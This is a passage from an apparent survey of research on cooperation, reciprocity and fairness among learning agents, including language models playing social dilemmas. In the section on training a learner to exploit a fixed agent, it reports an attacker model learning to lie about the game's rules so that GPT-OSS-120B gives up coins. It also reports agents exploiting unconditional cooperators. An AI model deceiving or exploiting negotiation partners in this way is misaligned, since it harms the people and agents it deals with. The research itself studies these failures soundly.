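Suppose w is 1 and γ is 0.9, and that cooperating would lower the agent's advantage by 1 and raise its partner's by 2. With a track record of +2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 2.6, so training makes cooperation more likely even though it leaves the agent worse off now. With a track record of −2, the adjusted advantage is −4.6, and cooperation becomes less likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does well mostly when its partner cooperates and badly when its partner defects. The rule therefore teaches the agent to help partners who have cooperated and to hurt those who have defected.

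The track record includes everything that went well or badly, whoever caused it, so an agent that did badly through its own poor moves would also learn to hurt its partner. The version for several agents in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one product for each of the other agents, but multiplies all of them by the same track record. This pushes an agent that one partner has cheated towards hurting the others as well.

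In repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 16 rounds, agents trained this way closely resembled tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tried a harder game in which seven agents harvest apples that stop growing back if the agents pick a patch bare. Five copies of the trained agent, playing alongside two greedy harvesters, scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a baseline agent trained to exploit. No other method averaged above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it isn't a measure of the method's typical performance.

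Advantage Alignment leaves the agent's reward unchanged. An agent trained this way helps its partner because doing so should bring it more reward later. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, wrote a dislike of inequality into the reward.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

Most of this work used small neural networks trained from scratch. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about cooperation, and their developers have also trained them to be considerate, so they might not learn to defect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three ten-round games.

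The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Piche and colleagues left out the game's name and labelled the moves A and B because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the game.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values. They state at the same time how many of each item they want, and if their claims exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Suppose there are 10 hats, worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob. If both claim all the hats, they get 5 each, worth 50 to Alice and 5 to Bob. If Bob claims none, Alice gets 100, so she gains 50 while he loses only 5. Bob can hope that she will do the same for him when he values an item more than she does.

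In Trust-and-Split, the agents divide only coins, and each agent's valuation is private. Each draws rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents send each other one message, in which they can lie about their hands, and then claim coins. Afterwards they see both hands and both claims, so a lie can have consequences in later rounds.

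Piche and colleagues first used naive learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself, with each side maximising its own reward. Their method, multi-agent GRPO, adapts a common way of training language models. It runs several games from the same random starting conditions and reinforces an agent's moves in the games where that agent earned more than its average in the other games.

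Every model ended up at the greedy payoff in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above it and drifted down as they lost their initial tendency to cooperate. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly improved before falling to the greedy payoff, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

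### What Advantage Alignment changed

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, in eight separate runs per game. In about half of the training games, the model played against an earlier version of itself, which kept it from learning to deal only with its latest version.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The average payoffs per round in the other two games were as follows.

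| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

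Greedy partners gained little from the Advantage Alignment agents but a lot from agents that cooperate unconditionally. Piche and colleagues trained these cooperators in Trust-and-Split by rewarding each agent for the total that both earned. They come close to the maximum of 50 when they play each other, but they also keep giving to a partner that never gives back.

The trained agents also took more than half when they met an unconditional cooperator. This would make sense for an agent that had learned only to avoid retaliation, since a partner that never retaliates is safe to exploit. An agent that disliked being ahead would have taken less.

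But the averages may exaggerate how much a typical agent exploited cooperators. In each of these two games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two treated cooperators as the greedy agents did, the other six earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split while the cooperators earned about 44, so the six did not exploit them. In Split No-Comm, the same rough calculation still has the trained agents earning more than the cooperators, 131 to 114.

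Piche and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using three runs for each comparison. Without the Advantage Alignment term, payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1, and play in the other two games became greedy as well. Without the earlier versions as opponents, payoffs fell to the greedy level in Split No-Comm but not in Trust-and-Split. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games.

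The weight w also had to be set carefully, because the agents became greedy if it was too small and could inflate the added term by doing badly themselves if it was too large. A poor track record and harm to the other agent both count as negative, so their product is positive. The method also did not transfer readily to Olmo 3, a model of similar size. Piche and colleagues kept the settings they had used for Qwen, and all three runs broke down into malformed output.

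A more basic restriction is that training requires the other agent's advantages, and therefore information about its rewards. Developers have this information when they train an agent against copies of itself, but usually not when their agent bargains with another company's agent or with a person. Once trained, the agent needs only what it can observe in the game, so a developer could train it in private and then deploy it among strangers. However, it might not reciprocate with strangers who play differently from its training partners.

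### Training a learner to exploit a fixed agent

A more demanding test is to freeze an agent and train another to earn as much as possible from it. Piche and colleagues ran this test in Trust-and-Split, with a naively trained Qwen model as the attacker.

The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model many times larger than the attacker. After about 50 training steps, the attacker began to exploit it, and the gap in their rewards kept widening. One of the attacker's tricks was to misstate the rules: when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was deceiving it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, the attacker began to exploit it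 after about 150 steps.

The attacker learned to cooperate, on average across eight runs, when it trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. It used the same naive learning that had produced greed when both sides were learning, but its partner now reciprocated from the start. This made cooperating more rewarding, as it is against tit-for-tat when δ is high enough. One agent that reciprocates reliably can therefore teach a selfish learner to cooperate with it, though this training gives the learner no reason to cooperate with anyone who doesn't reciprocate.

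The comparison favored the Advantage Alignment agent, however, because it had trained extensively on this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Piche and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. The test shows that a specialized agent can easily exploit a general-purpose model, but not how GPT-OSS-120B would perform with more reasoning or its own training on the game. A different kind of attack might also beat the Advantage Alignment agent.

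### Inferring whether a partner reciprocates

Tit-for-tat reacts to a partner's last move, so it cannot distinguish an accident from selfishness. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players will go on retaliating in turn. It also needs a game with one cooperative move and one uncooperative one. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that avoids both problems by inferring how much its partner values other players' welfare. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. In a two-player game it maximises:

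U = own payoff + (belief that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator) × partner's payoff

Suppose Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator, can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3 × the probability he assigns to Alice also being a Bayesian Reciprocator, so he gives if that probability exceeds 1/3. It starts at 1/2, so he gives at first. If Alice then refuses to help him, he concludes that she is probably selfish, lowers the probability and stops giving. But if Bob had refused first, her refusal would be weaker evidence of selfishness, because another Bayesian Reciprocator might also have refused him. To tell these cases apart, Bob has to keep track of what Alice believes about him, which he works out from the events they have both seen.

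Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where players copy the types that earn the most. Each encounter was a new game with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. Against selfish players and unconditional altruists, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, it stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of actions were errors. It also outcompeted a player that tried to keep its running total equal to its partner's. When players could watch each other's interactions, reputation allowed it to cooperate even with partners it met only once.

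The Bayesian Reciprocator also did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Simpler cooperative strategies, including tit-for-tat, broke down when the error rate exceeded 10 percent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated error rates two to three times as high. It is more likely to treat a defection as an accident when it is more confident that its partner is cooperative.

These simulations show that such an agent could thrive, but not that a neural network would learn to become one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote the utility function by hand, and the agent learned only which partners shared it. The agent also started with a list of the types it could meet in the tournament, so it never had to interpret a partner whose type wasn't on the list.

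A Bayesian Reciprocator also has no preference for equal shares. When it is certain of its partner, it values only the sum of their payoffs, so it is indifferent between splitting 10 units 5–5 and 9–1. If it has any doubt, it prefers to keep all 10. As a responder in a single ultimatum game, it could never gain by refusing an offer, because it assigns no negative value to a greedy partner's payoff.

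### Reciprocity can sustain unequal shares

Reciprocity gives each side a reason to keep to an arrangement, but the arrangement need not be fair. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate for two rounds, and in every third round Alice defects while Bob still cooperates. She averages about 3.7 per round and he averages 2. Each keeps to this pattern as long as the other does, but if either departs from it, both defect from then on and get 1 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, neither gains by departing, so Bob is better off accepting the worse deal than ending it.

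Foerster and colleagues note that, by the folk theorem, the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Some are equal and others are lopsided. Duque and colleagues mention that Press and Dyson described strategies in 2012 that extort cooperation from a rational partner. Duque and colleagues also prove that Advantage Alignment leaves any existing Nash equilibrium unchanged. At an equilibrium, every move a player still makes does exactly as well as the player's average, so all the advantages are zero and the added term disappears. If two agents have settled into a lopsided bargain or permanent mutual defection, the rule doesn't push them to leave it.

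The problem is mostly not visible in these experiments because the games are symmetric. In Trust-and-Split, the agents earn the most together when all the coins in a round go to whoever values them more. This policy splits the coins evenly over many rounds only because both agents draw the winning hand equally often. If Alice drew the winning hand in nine rounds out of ten, the same policy would give her nine tenths of the coins and would still count as full cooperation.

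Bob might reasonably object and claim half the coins in every round. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) is about such conflicts, in which agents follow incompatible norms for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them both. Alice would see Bob's claim to half as a defection, and he would see her claim to everything the same way. If both reciprocate, they will punish each other, even though each is willing to cooperate on terms they consider fair.

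## Fairness written into the reward of interacting agents

Advantage Alignment trains agents to reciprocate, but it gives them no incentive to object to an unequal bargain. Designers can add one by including a term in the reward that depends on how well the other agents are doing. Experiments with such rewards can show which concerns lead to fair behavior and how much the designers have to specify.

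### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in two games for five agents. In Cleanup, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, but apples grow only if someone cleans waste out of a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam, which lowers the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

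Suppose Alice eats an apple at one step and Bob eats one at the next. Applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula at each step would penalise both of them twice, although they have eaten the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total:

new total = k × old total + latest reward

The constant k is below 1, so older rewards count for less. If k is 0.9, Alice's total after the second step is 0.9 and Bob's is 1, a gap of only 0.1. At every step, an agent's reward is what it has just earned, minus α times its average shortfall in these totals, and minus β times its average excess. Each agent could see everyone's total.

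The strongest results came with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, β has to exceed 0.4 to make a difference, but with a running total, the same apple keeps reducing an agent's reward for many steps. If k were 0.95, a lead of one apple over everyone else would reduce the agent's reward by 0.05 at first and by about 1 in total, before discounting, which equals the reward for the apple.

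Ordinary agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead did much better, and two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, because this lets the others eat. Disliking being behind did not help, since fining another agent doesn't clean the river.

In Harvest, by contrast, disliking being ahead brought only a small improvement. A single agent that disliked being behind was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Each fine destroyed 51 points, so the group lost a large part of what it harvested.

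Timing explains part of the benefit. Agents that learn by trial and error are bad at connecting an action with a distant loss, such as the damage from overharvesting, but the penalty for inequality comes almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. So the inequality term worked partly by giving agents early feedback, and another well-timed penalty might have had the same effect.

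A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the agents valued equality for its own sake. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, where they could affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents that disliked being ahead pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other room, although doing so could only lose them apples. Agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained none. As in the dictator game, the other agent could not retaliate, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the sharing.

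However, agents that dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. This is why Cleanup required a whole group of such agents.

### Preferences that exist only during training

Designers can also give agents social preferences during training and remove them afterward. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) divided agents into random groups in each training episode and gave each member random shares of the others' rewards. In one episode, 30 percent of Alice's reward might come from Bob's payoff, and in the next, none of it. Each agent received only a noisy reading of these shares, and some readings were noisier than others. When Alice's reading was too noisy to show whether Bob benefited from her success, she had to judge by his actions.

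Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with no sharing and no noise. Agents trained selfishly defected against each other, while those trained with the random preferences cooperated with each other. The latter also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

The noise had to differ between the agents. When both received identical readings, they never learned to reciprocate and both ended up defecting. When their readings differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Baker also found it important to have agents play some of their training games against earlier versions of themselves.

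In Cleanup and Harvest, by contrast, randomly shared rewards were enough for cooperation, and the uncertainty made no important difference. This makes sense if agents mainly learn from uncertainty to respond to their partners, while shared rewards make helping worthwhile.

Baker's agents could also respond to reputation. In groups of three that took turns playing, an agent usually treated a player it had watched but not played with as that player had treated others. Agents were less reliable at remembering an earlier partner. In some training runs, they cooperated up to 60 percent more with a partner they had cooperated with before than with a known defector, but Baker calls this far from perfect.

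Reciprocity didn't make outcomes more equal in a third game, Oasis, where there was only enough food for two of the three agents. Selfishly trained agents died about equally often. Baker's agents earned more and died less, but one agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode because the other two formed an alliance and mostly kept the third away from the food. Baker's training rewarded agents for each other's success but didn't reward equality.

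### Helping whoever is worst off

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, argue that designers should supply the standard of fairness, because agents that learn what is right from what others already do may learn to continue an unfair practice. Woodgate and colleagues use the maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which favours whatever most improves the position of the worst-off.

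Their agents, called RAWL·E, gather berries and can eat them or throw them to others. An agent gets an extra 0.4 reward when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Well-being is roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. In one version of the game, each of four agents could harvest only its own plot, and some plots grew more berries than others. Over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps, Woodgate and colleagues found the following averages.

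| | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 = equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in the two rows on berries eaten were not statistically significant. The others were, though the difference in episode length was tiny.

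The comparison does not isolate the effect of the maximin term. To avoid giving RAWL·E agents more reward overall, Woodgate and colleagues cut these agents' reward for eating or finding a berry from 1 to 0.8, but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This change alone makes throwing more attractive relative to eating. A third group with the lower rewards and no maximin term would have separated the two effects. Woodgate and colleagues also did not mix the two kinds of agent, so the comparison does not show whether selfish agents would exploit RAWL·E agents' generosity.

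### Estimating what others receive

Like Advantage Alignment, a reward based on inequality requires information about what the other agents earn, which is rarely available outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn from its own experience how much reward an event brings, then use this to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. For example, an agent that has earned 1 for eating an apple estimates that the others also earn 1 when they eat one. The agents still needed the others' observations and actions during training, which would not always be available either.

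Mohamed and colleagues also changed what the agents compared by adding a look-ahead, which estimates what an agent would go on to earn in the other's position. Without the look-ahead, an agent in Cleanup that has just cleaned the river looks poorer than one that has just eaten, even though apples are about to grow for it.

Agents that could see everyone's true rewards and were rewarded when the others did well produced the most apples in Cleanup, 1,530 per episode. But the poorest of the five agents earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead produced about 12 percent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

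These agents also produced more than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. But the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding rewards helps. It also gave them only a weak penalty for being ahead, because they stopped eating altogether when Mohamed and colleagues used a strong one.

The look-ahead also caused problems when agents could see only the 15-by-15 area around them. Its estimates of the others' prospects were wrong, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation.

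Mohamed and colleagues also found problems in a seven-agent version of Harvest, where inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting. The group's average total reward was −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had used the same kind of reward to make the harvest sustainable. The two experiments differed in group size and learning algorithm, among other things, so it is hard to say why the reward failed here, but success in one version of a game doesn't guarantee success in another.

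In a further test, two of the five agents in Cleanup earned a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1. Although the agents had a built-in aversion to unequal rewards, these two ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward. This happened even when agents could see the true rewards.

Wei (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for others' rewards with a concern for equality. In two games, the agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than ordinary or inequity-averse agents did. The results suggest that altruism encouraged agents to contribute to the common good, while fairness made their contributions mutual.

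According to Mohamed and colleagues, Wei applies a constant elasticity of substitution function to agents' expected future returns. One parameter of this function sets how far one agent's gain can make up for another's loss. Returns of 9 and 1 count as 5 if gains make up for losses completely, as 1.8 at one intermediate setting, and as 1 if only the worse-off agent matters, which is the maximin principle. Returns of 5 and 5 count as 5 at every setting. Agents with this reward still need to see what the others earn.

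### When responders become lenient

More concern for fairness does not always make an agent stricter about unfair offers. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, simulated a proposer and a responder who play the ultimatum game repeatedly and remember the last round. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the total, and the responder picks one of the same three numbers as the least it will accept. Each player learns two values for every choice. One is based on its own payoff and the other on a bonus r, which it gets if both payoffs are equal. It then chooses by a weighted sum:

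value = (1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value

In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, players with no fairness bonus chose the even split about 85 percent of the time. Adding the bonus raised the share of even offers to nearly 100 percent. With r at 0.2, responders mostly insisted on half when ω was 0.2, mostly accepted 0.3 when ω was 0.5, and mostly insisted on half again when ω was 0.8.

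A rough calculation, ignoring later rounds, accounts for much of this. The players choose at random 1 percent of the time, so even a fair proposer occasionally offers 0.3. A responder who accepts gets 0.3 but no fairness bonus, for a reward of 0.3 × (1 − ω). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal, so the responder's reward is 0.2 × ω. Accepting is better if ω is below 0.6. When ω is 0.5, accepting is worth 0.15 and rejecting 0.10. When ω is 0.8, the values are 0.06 and 0.16.

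When the weight ω is 0.2, a proposer tends to lower its offer once it finds that the responder will accept less. The responder therefore protects its future payoffs by insisting on half, even though by this calculation it should also be lenient. At 0.5, the proposer offers half anyway, so the responder loses little by accepting an occasional low offer. Its leniency at 0.5 doesn't mean that it cares less about fairness.

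The return to strictness depends on the designers counting an outcome as fair when both players get nothing. As a result, when ω is close to 1, responders choose all three thresholds about equally often, including the one that rejects an even split.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a proposer that cared only about its own payoff. It learned to offer half when the responder cared enough about fairness, and 0.3 otherwise. It had learned from scratch to be fair for the same reason as the fearful proposer. This proposer remembered only its own last offer, not the responder's threshold. That change alone eliminated the even splits that selfish players had reached in the earlier study, so the outcome depended on the players' memory as well as their values.

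### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied a similar approach to language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to An and Du's *MoralReason* (2026), the model reads a description of the game so far and chooses a move. Different versions of the reward represent utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their results for everyone, and deontological ethics, which judges them by duties.

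A utilitarian reward and a deontological one can teach the model different behaviour in this game, though neither is a preference for equal shares. Suppose the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, with the usual values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner cooperates, the model's reward is 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, it is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The model should therefore cooperate even with a partner that never does. A deontological reward might instead penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, which leaves the model free to retaliate against one who has just defected.

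The trained models carried their behaviour over to similar games. An and Du argue that this is weak evidence of a general moral principle, because the test games resembled the training game and the models were trained extensively. They also object that the training rewarded only the chosen move, not the reasoning behind it. The first objection leaves open whether the models learned a principle, since a model that had learned one would also do well in similar games. A game such as Trust-and-Split would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out what a fair claim is instead of just picking the move that resembles cooperation.

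Developers can give a model similar preferences through supervised training on examples derived from a utility function, as in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). They can also state the objective in words. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) trained language models towards Collective Agency, an open-ended value meant to go beyond helpfulness and harmlessness. The models scored their own answers to automatically generated tasks, so no human labels were needed.

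*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) proposes aligning language models with collective values through deliberation among several agents. Self-play is an easy way to generate practice for this, but two copies of a model share the same tendencies, so they may reach agreement more easily than people with conflicting interests would. If a model also scores the agreements against a written objective, what counts as fair depends on how that model interprets the objective. The designer still supplies the standard, but has less control over how it is applied than with a formula.

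### What the designers fixed and what the agents learned

In the experiments with simulated agents, the designers and the agents contributed the following.

| | Fixed by the designers | Learned through play |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Dislike of being ahead or behind | Who cleans, whom to fine |
| Baker | Random shared rewards, removed for testing | When to cooperate, whom to team up with |
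| Woodgate and colleagues | Reward for helping the worst-off | When to throw a berry |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Dislike of inequality or concern for others | What others earn, how to divide the cleaning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bonus for equal payoffs and its weight | What to offer, what to accept |

The designers also decided whose rewards to compare. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalised differences between the average rewards of two groups, such as agents that could move every turn and those that could move only every second turn. Two groups can have the same average even when rewards differ widely within each group, but La Malfa and colleagues report that their method did not increase inequality overall.

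Hughes and colleagues' agents still had to learn that two of the five should clean, and Zhang and colleagues' responders had to learn that they could safely overlook an occasional low offer. But learning to satisfy a built-in preference is different from learning a norm, which depends on what others expect and enforce.

Woodgate and colleagues say that their agents learned norms. They count a behaviour as a norm once at least 90 percent of the agents have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. In one such norm, an agent throws a berry when it is healthy, has some berries and its neighbour is doing badly. The agents came to behave alike, but this could be because they all had the same reward. What Woodgate and colleagues call a sanction is part of the agent's own reward, and no other agent imposes it.

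Harvest comes closer to a fairness norm, because an agent that took too much could expect a fine from another agent. But the agents did not need to agree on how much was too much. One agent that disliked having less than the others was enough to produce the fines, and the rest may have learned only to avoid them.

A game called Escape Room shows how a shared rule could help. In the five-agent version, three agents have to pull a lever and lose 1 point each so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Mohamed and colleagues' agents learned to do this, but the same ones pulled the lever every time. Giving them a record of who had come out ahead in earlier episodes spread the losses among them, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the possible total, because the agents had no rule for whose turn it was to pull the lever, which a norm of taking turns would have provided.

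## Learning a group's norms from its sanctions and reputations

A newcomer to a group has to learn its norms, such as taking turns at an unpleasant job, often without anyone stating them. She can watch who gets scolded, who gets help and what people avoid doing.

Researchers who build agents that learn norms tend to define a norm as a public classification of acts as approved or disapproved, backed by sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's work on legal order. The definition separates what an agent can do from what the group lets it do. For example, a customer can jump a queue, but the people in it will object.

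A newcomer has to learn what behavior the group accepts, and also needs a reason to follow these norms and perhaps to help enforce them. Researchers have usually let agents learn part of this and built in the rest.

### Punishing with the group

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an agent that learns from a shared record of punishments. The agents can punish each other by zapping with a beam. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Every agent can access the whole record.

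Each agent trains a classifier on this record. Given a scene, the classifier estimates the probability that an agent in that position would zap someone. The agent then gets a bonus for zapping someone when the probability is at least a half, and a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for doing so when it is lower. If it doesn't zap anyone, it gets neither.

A zapped agent freezes for 25 steps, and it loses 10 points if it is zapped again soon afterwards. Suppose that early in training, agents happen to zap idlers more than workers. Once the classifiers learn this pattern, agents earn a bonus for zapping idlers, so they do it more, and idling carries a heavier penalty. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

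They tested it in two games where agents must share the work and agree on which work to do. In one, berries come in red, green and blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Everyone does better if the field is mostly one colour, but replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, which exposes free-riders. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind.

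Agents with the classifier earned more than ordinary agents in both games. In the berry game, the leading colour also came to cover more than half of the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as ordinary agents did in the berry game and more often in the Cleanup variant, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. In the Cleanup variant, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the full record.

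Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps, because earnings rose sharply and then fell when training continued. They are not sure why, but punishment may have been so effective that agents stopped committing some offences. The record would then no longer contain examples of those offences, and the classifiers may have stopped classifying them as offences.

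One advantage of this method over the inequity-averse rewards of Hughes and colleagues is that agents need to see only each other's sanctions, not each other's rewards. People could take part too, since they can honk at a badly driven car but can't continuously report how satisfied they are. However, the designers built in the agents' motive to punish in line with the group.

The group can also settle on a norm that nobody would have chosen. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green, yet some groups ended up growing mostly blue. A blue field gives every agent a reward of 1 per berry, while a red field gives 2 to the agents that prefer red and 1 to the rest. Blue is therefore the only colour that rewards all agents equally if they eat equally many berries. Agents that prefer green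 lose nothing if the field changes from blue to red, but if they disliked having less than others, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, they would rather keep it blue. The agents in this experiment have no such dislike, and they ended up with blue because of chance events early in training.

### Reputations that make helping pay

A group can also sanction people by refusing to help those with a bad reputation. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) study this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. Observers then label the donor good or bad according to a fixed rule, and everyone knows everyone's label. Under four well-known rules, observers label donors as follows.

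| | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under Image Scoring, a donor who punishes a bad recipient by refusing to help gets a bad label herself. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whether she helps or refuses, so bad labels spread. Stern Judging avoids both problems because a donor keeps her good label by refusing bad recipients and helping good ones.

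The agents learn by trial and error. In every situation it can face, each agent keeps a value for helping and a value for refusing, and chooses the action with the higher value. Suppose the donor loses 1 point by helping and the recipient gains 10. After helping, the donor moves its value for helping a tenth of the way towards −1. When it is next a recipient, it credits the result to its last act as a donor. It moves that act's value a tenth of the way towards 10 if it gets help, or towards 0 if it doesn't.

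If the values of helping and refusing both start at 0, the value of helping first drops to −0.1, then rises to 0.91 when someone helps the agent in return. The value of refusing stays at 0 if the next donor turns the agent away, so the agent learns to help. But if the next donor helps it anyway, the value of refusing rises to 1 and the agent learns to refuse. Helping ends up with the higher value only if donors treat agents who help better than those who refuse, and the labels let donors do this.

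In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated reinforcement learners in a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5, in runs of 250,000 interactions. Under the Stern Judging rule, the agents could reach high levels of cooperation, with similar average payoffs in the two groups. Rules that judge conduct towards insiders and outsiders differently could lead to cooperation that benefits only the majority.

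Even a good rule doesn't guarantee cooperation. If everyone else refuses to help, a lone helper helps at a loss, so universal refusal is always stable. Smit and Santos report that when helping brings only a small benefit, the group reaches fair cooperation only if some agents cooperate from the start. They also found that fewer rules led to fair cooperation among learning agents than their mathematical analysis had suggested.

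These agents learned how to act under a reputation rule, but Smit and Santos chose the rule. They describe an earlier experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues in which agents learned how to assign reputations themselves. Those agents could sustain cooperation with the help of a form of self-play and some agents that did not learn.

### Inferring rules from restraint

A newcomer can learn about a group's rules even when nobody breaks them. If a hungry person walks past an unguarded apple, there may be a rule against taking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. It starts with 68 possible rules and gives each a low initial probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not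 taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent dirty.

Whenever another agent acts, the learner estimates how likely the act would be with and without each rule. To do so, it calculates how much each available action is worth to that agent, including any loss from breaking the rule, and assumes that agents usually choose the more valuable actions. It then updates each rule's probability using Bayes' theorem.

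For example, suppose the learner gives a 5 percent probability to a rule against picking the last apple in a patch. It sees Alice standing next to such an apple. She would take it 80 percent of the time if there were no rule, and 5 percent of the time if there were. She leaves it, so the new probability is:

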